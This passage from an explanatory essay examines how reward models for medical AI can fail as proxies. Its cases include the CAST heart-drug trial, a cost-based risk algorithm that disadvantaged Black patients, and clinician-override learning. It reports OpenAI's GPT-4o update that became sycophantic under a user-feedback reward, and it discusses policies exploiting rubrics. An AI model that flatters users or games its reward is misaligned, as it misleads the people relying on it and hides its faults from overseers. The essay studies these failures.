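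The physicians' comments also describe dangerous errors. The model sometimes proposed new drugs without mentioning what the patient was already taking, which is especially risky with opioids. It sometimes inferred a heart attack from weak evidence and recommended aggressive treatment. In 16 of the obesity cases, it mixed up patient information. Nagar and colleagues propose new criteria for drug interactions and patient age, which should help with those two problems, but someone has to notice each kind of error before writing a criterion for it.

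### Correcting the labels

Mistakes in the labels can also carry over into the trained model. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, studied MedCalc-Bench, a set of 11,000 exercises in calculating medical scores from patient notes. One of these scores is LACE, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital. For example, a patient gets 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for other illnesses and 2 for two recent emergency visits, for a total of 11.

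The original answers came from GPT-4, which read the notes, and computer programs, which added up the points. Ye and colleagues had language models check these answers and independently recalculate them, then sent the most disputed cases to physicians. The researchers flagged more than a quarter of the test answers as probable errors. Some questions had no valid answer because the notes lacked the necessary information.

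Ye and colleagues then trained the same model twice by reinforcement learning, changing only which answers earned a reward. Training on the corrected answers raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, measured against labels that agreed better with physicians' judgement. The errors did not cancel out in training, although the researchers had thought they might.

These calculations have right answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about matters of taste or judgement. It is still a reason for caution about both rubric projects, which rely on language models for most of their labels. The study also suggests that physicians' time can be used efficiently by having automatic checks find the doubtful labels and asking physicians to review those.

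### Choosing between comparisons and criteria

The argument for comparisons is that experts know more than they can write down, as Lin and colleagues' study of business proposals suggests. In medicine, the family doctors approved the criteria without revealing that they disliked exhaustive answers, but showed this dislike in their blinded choices. Criteria don't remove disagreement either, since the HealthBench physicians often disagreed about a single criterion.

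Rating answers on separate criteria works better than an overall comparison when a single error should be enough to reject an answer. An overall comparison gives a reward model the same label whether an answer won because it avoided a fatal dose or because it was easier to read. With separate criteria, designers can see the reason and reject any answer with a fatal dose, however well it does on the other criteria. MOOVE suggests that clinicians usually choose the safer answer when they notice a difference in safety. The greater risk is that a reward model will learn to predict their choices from features other than safety.

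A sensible compromise would be to screen answers with criteria for the few errors that physicians agree are unacceptable, then use comparisons to choose among the answers that pass. Physicians would write or thoroughly revise the criteria themselves, which is more realistic for a list of ten than for the rubrics of 50,000 questions. Comparing only answers that pass would stop the reward model from learning that clear writing can make up for a dangerous error.

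Designers could test whether the policy is exploiting the rubric by saving versions of it throughout training and having physicians who did not help with the rubric compare their answers without knowing which version produced them. If the rubric score keeps rising after the physicians' preference has peaked, training has gone too far, as in Gao and colleagues' simulations. The physicians should also record every dangerous error in each version's answers, including errors that the rubric doesn't cover.

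## Proxy failures seen in practice

Blinded ratings of written advice are made before any patient follows the advice, so they can't show how relying on a plausible proxy affects patients. That requires acting on the proxy and then measuring the true goal, as cardiologists did in the 1980s.

### Fewer extra heartbeats and more deaths

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart problems. Three new drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients whose irregular rhythm was life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States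 eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths.

The number of extra beats was a surrogate endpoint, meaning a laboratory measurement or physical sign that researchers use in place of how a patient feels, functions or survives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested it in heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs. Only the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug were then randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo, so every patient in the main comparison had already improved on the proxy while taking a drug.

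After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 assigned to a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Most of the extra deaths were sudden deaths, the kind doctors had hoped to prevent. Fleming and DeMets count 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo, which accounts for 27 of the 37 extra deaths. The drugs reduced the ordinary extra beats but apparently provoked rarer, fatal rhythm disturbances. Fleming and DeMets warn that even in hindsight they can only speculate about why surrogates like this one fail. But the fourfold risk came from comparing patients who happened to have more or fewer extra beats, so it couldn't show what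 would happen when a drug removed them.

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that the drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, with no sign of this danger. This is probably because some patients with heart disease die whatever drug they take, so without a placebo group, deaths caused by a drug look like deaths from the disease. The researchers then tested moricizine and, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems. Moricizine also increased the risk of death.

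Cardiologists chose this proxy based on what they knew about the disease, not by learning it from comparisons, but comparisons would probably have led to the same mistake. If cardiologists in 1988 had compared pairs of heart recordings, they would have preferred the ones with fewer extra beats and rarely disagreed. A reward model would have fitted their answers well, and a policy trained on it would have prescribed encainide.

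### Health costs in place of health needs

US health systems use commercial programs to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one that affected millions of patients and scored their risk by predicting the cost of their care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

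The bias arose because unequal access to care means that the US spends less on Black patients than on white patients. A simplified model shows how this affects the scores. Suppose a patient's cost is

$$c = a \times n$$

where $n$ is the patient's need and $a$ is access to care. One group has an access of 1, another has 0.8, and the program offers help to everyone with a predicted cost above 10. Patients in the first group qualify at a need of 10, but patients in the second must reach 12.5, so they have to be 25% sicker to get the same help. The program could predict every patient's cost perfectly and this gap would remain.

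Cost had looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. The researchers found the problem when they compared the scores with other evidence of illness, separately for Black and white patients. This required only a second measure of health that didn't depend on spending in the same way, so they didn't have to run a trial or wait for deaths.

This case is further from preference learning than the heart drug case, because the designers picked a convenient label and nobody judged which of two patients was in greater need. Asking doctors that question would have kept cost out of the label, but might not have removed all of its influence. A patient with poor access to care has had fewer tests and diagnoses, so doctors comparing two records could easily mistake the patient with the thinner record for the healthier one.

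### User approval in the reward

OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the closest of these cases to preference learning, because part of the reward came from people's judgements of answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chatbots on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

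OpenAI doesn't give the weights, but invented ones show how little it can take. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and user feedback scores it 0.6 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, flattery changes the total reward by

$$0.8 \times (-0.3) + 0.2 \times 0.6 = -0.12$$

and training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is +0.06 and training encourages it, although neither signal has changed its view of flattery.

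The update passed most of its checks. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Much of this was the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so the test was poorly suited to finding a fault in that signal.

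OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh vague unease against good numbers. It chose to rely on the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models have a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025), but OpenAI was not measuring whether the model met that goal.

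The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has given neither a figure for how much more sycophantic the model became nor an experiment that separates the effect of user feedback from the other changes. The feedback also came from ordinary users rating single answers, not experts comparing two. Still, one part of the explanation applies directly to medicine. In its first statement, quoted in *30th April 2025* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users rate an answer moments after reading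 it, long before they know whether the advice was good. Similarly, a doctor who compares two hospital stays at discharge doesn't know how either patient will be a year later.

### Learning from doctors who overrule the program

A program already in use could collect experts' preferences without asking them to compare options. Reviews have found that doctors override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose treating each override as a pairwise preference for the clinician's action over the program's advice. If the clinician changes the dose instead of rejecting the drug, the designers also learn that the advice was nearly right and whether the dose should have been higher or lower.

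The main example is a patient with heart failure for whom guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts the advice. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. A third clinician, who is newly trained, accepts the advice, but she accepts 95% of all advice. Counting these as two votes for the drug and one against would obscure the fact that only the experienced doctor had weighed the advice.

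Singh and colleagues therefore sort overrides by their cause:

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the designers update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something that isn't in the record, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine | The description of the patient |
| Judgement | Has the same information and disagrees | The reward model |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing (they discard the override) |
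| Protocol | Has to follow a local rule | The description of the organisation |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The model of the clinician's capability |

Clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so a classifier has to infer the type from the alternative they chose, their past overrides, what their colleagues did and any reason they gave. If the classifier mistakes a doctor's well-founded objection for a lack of skill, the objection gets little weight.

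The capability model gives each clinician a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, which can change as the clinician gains experience. The reward model then weights the clinician's choices by

$$\beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa$$

where $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are positive constants. The weighting is there to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a program learns to stop giving advice that is correct but difficult to follow. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refer the patient because they are unsure how to start the drug, and 15 skilled clinicians start it. With equal weights, the reward model learns that referral is better. The program then stops recommending a drug that the patient needs, when the clinicians needed help with prescribing it. Singh and colleagues would keep the advice and add support for the less experienced, such as a safety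 checklist and a dosing schedule.

Whether the weighting works depends on the constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.2 for the 35 clinicians and 0.9 for the 15 skilled clinicians. If $\beta_0$ is 0.1 and $\beta_1$ is 1, each clinician's weight is 0.3 in the larger group and 1.0 in the skilled group, so the skilled group outweighs the larger one by 15 to 10.5. If $\beta_0$ is 1 and $\beta_1$ is 0.5, the larger group has a total weight of 38.5 against about 22, and referral still wins. Singh and colleagues call their framework robust to suppression bias by construction, but they don't set the constants.

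Estimating $\kappa$ is harder still. The method fits the two models in turn, and it gives clinicians a higher capability rating when the current reward model predicts their choices better. A clinician who accepts every recommendation is easy to predict and could get a high rating. A program that recommended encainide in 1988 would have given a low rating to a cardiologist who refused to prescribe it, and her overrides would have lost influence just when they were most valuable. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They also recognise that giving skilled clinicians more weight amplifies any bias those clinicians share.

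The program can also remove evidence of its own mistakes. Once it stops recommending referrals to a cardiologist, nobody can accept or override that advice, so no new data show that some patients needed a referral. Override rates fall, and the program appears to be working well. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally reintroducing unpopular recommendations on test cases and tracking which advice the program no longer gives.

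Singh and colleagues' main protection against all of this is a separate check against patient outcomes, which they keep out of the training loss. If the actions a finished reward model prefers go with worse outcomes in held-out data, the designers reject the model and start again. Outcomes are the right kind of evidence because they don't come from the clinicians' judgement. But clinicians don't override at random. They may refer their sickest patients, which would make referral look harmful, so the check faces the same confounding as the sepsis studies. Singh and colleagues say the check is only as good as the causal analysis behind it, which they leave to others.

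Their choice of outcomes is also a concern, given that cost failed as a measure of need. They consider the clearest source of outcome data to be a US payment scheme that rewards clinics if a patient's blood sugar or blood pressure reaches a set threshold within a year. They call the result a ground-truth label, but both measurements are surrogate endpoints. The reward also depends on the clinic's payment contract, so the same treatment can score differently for two identical patients.

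*Learning from Disagreement* contains no trial data. The proposal grew out of work on a single live platform, and its override rates are illustrative. Singh and colleagues say that validation is under way and that they will report it separately. The other projects closest to patient care also haven't measured whether patients do better when a reward learned from expert preferences guides their care. Tan and colleagues ran their sepsis policies on stored records, Nagar and colleagues had physicians judge written answers, and Karimi and colleagues trained a surgical robot that cut beef muscle.

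### Testing a reward like a surrogate endpoint

Medical statisticians have worked out what a surrogate must do before it can replace the real outcome in a trial. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. Fleming and DeMets credit Prentice with two conditions, which lecture slides from the University of Washington write as

$$P(T \mid S) \neq P(T) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

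The left-hand condition is that the surrogate carries information about the outcome. The right-hand condition is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the outcome, so the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. Researchers can usually verify the first condition easily, but not the second.

For a sepsis policy, $S$ would be the learned reward and $Z$ would be whether the policy or usual care chose the doses. Suppose that under usual care 60% of stays get a high reward and 5% of those patients die, while 30% die among the rest. Overall, 15% die. The new policy raises the share of high-reward stays to 80%. If the reward captures the policy's whole effect, deaths fall to

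$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 10\%$$

But if the policy has found doses that earn a high reward without helping, a high reward no longer predicts survival as it did in the recorded stays. If 12% of the high-reward patients die under the new policy, overall deaths rise to 15.6%. Tan and colleagues showed that their reward tracks survival in recorded stays, which supports the left-hand condition. Checking the other condition requires data from patients treated under the policy.

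Fleming and DeMets describe several ways a surrogate can fail, and each could happen to a learned reward. The surrogate may accompany the disease without being part of how it does harm, like the number of blood tests in a reward model that learned to count them. The treatment may act only on the part of the disease that the surrogate reflects. It may also work in a way the surrogate doesn't measure, in which case a policy would wrongly avoid the treatment. Most important, in their view, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease, as encainide apparently did.

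A surrogate that works for one treatment can also fail for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths by 30%. By the same reasoning, a trial that supports using a reward model with one policy doesn't show that the model will work with another.

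Evidence against a treatment also has limits. The 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the official warning against flecainide for patients like those in CAST, but argues that doctors went too far in extending the result to other heart conditions without direct data.

Surrogates are still useful despite these failures. Fleming and DeMets recommend them for early trials, to decide which treatments deserve a large trial that measures what matters to patients. Designers could use a learned reward in the same way, to choose among fifty candidate policies, then test the best one or two against usual care and count deaths, organ failure and recovery. Such a trial needs thousands of patients to detect a modest benefit, but harm on the scale of CAST would show up much sooner, which is a good reason to look at the results while the trial is running.

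Regulators can also approve a treatment based on a surrogate and require evidence on the real outcome later. The FDA approved flosequinan, a heart-failure drug, because it helped some patients to exercise more, on condition that a trial measured its effect on deaths. Patients taking the drug in that trial had a 43% higher risk of death, and the manufacturer withdrew it. A treatment policy could similarly be released provisionally for a limited group of patients, with a deadline for the outcome trial's results.

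Monitoring a product after release is a weaker safeguard without a comparison group. OpenAI noticed its mistake within days because anyone could see the flattery. The companies behind encainide and flecainide had records on thousands of patients but did not notice the harm. Harm from bad sepsis advice would also be hard to notice, since many sepsis patients die even under good care. A hospital could keep a comparison group by assigning a random share of patients to usual care for as long as the policy is in use. It should compare outcomes separately for groups with different access to care, and repeat the comparison whenever the designers retrain the reward model or the policy.
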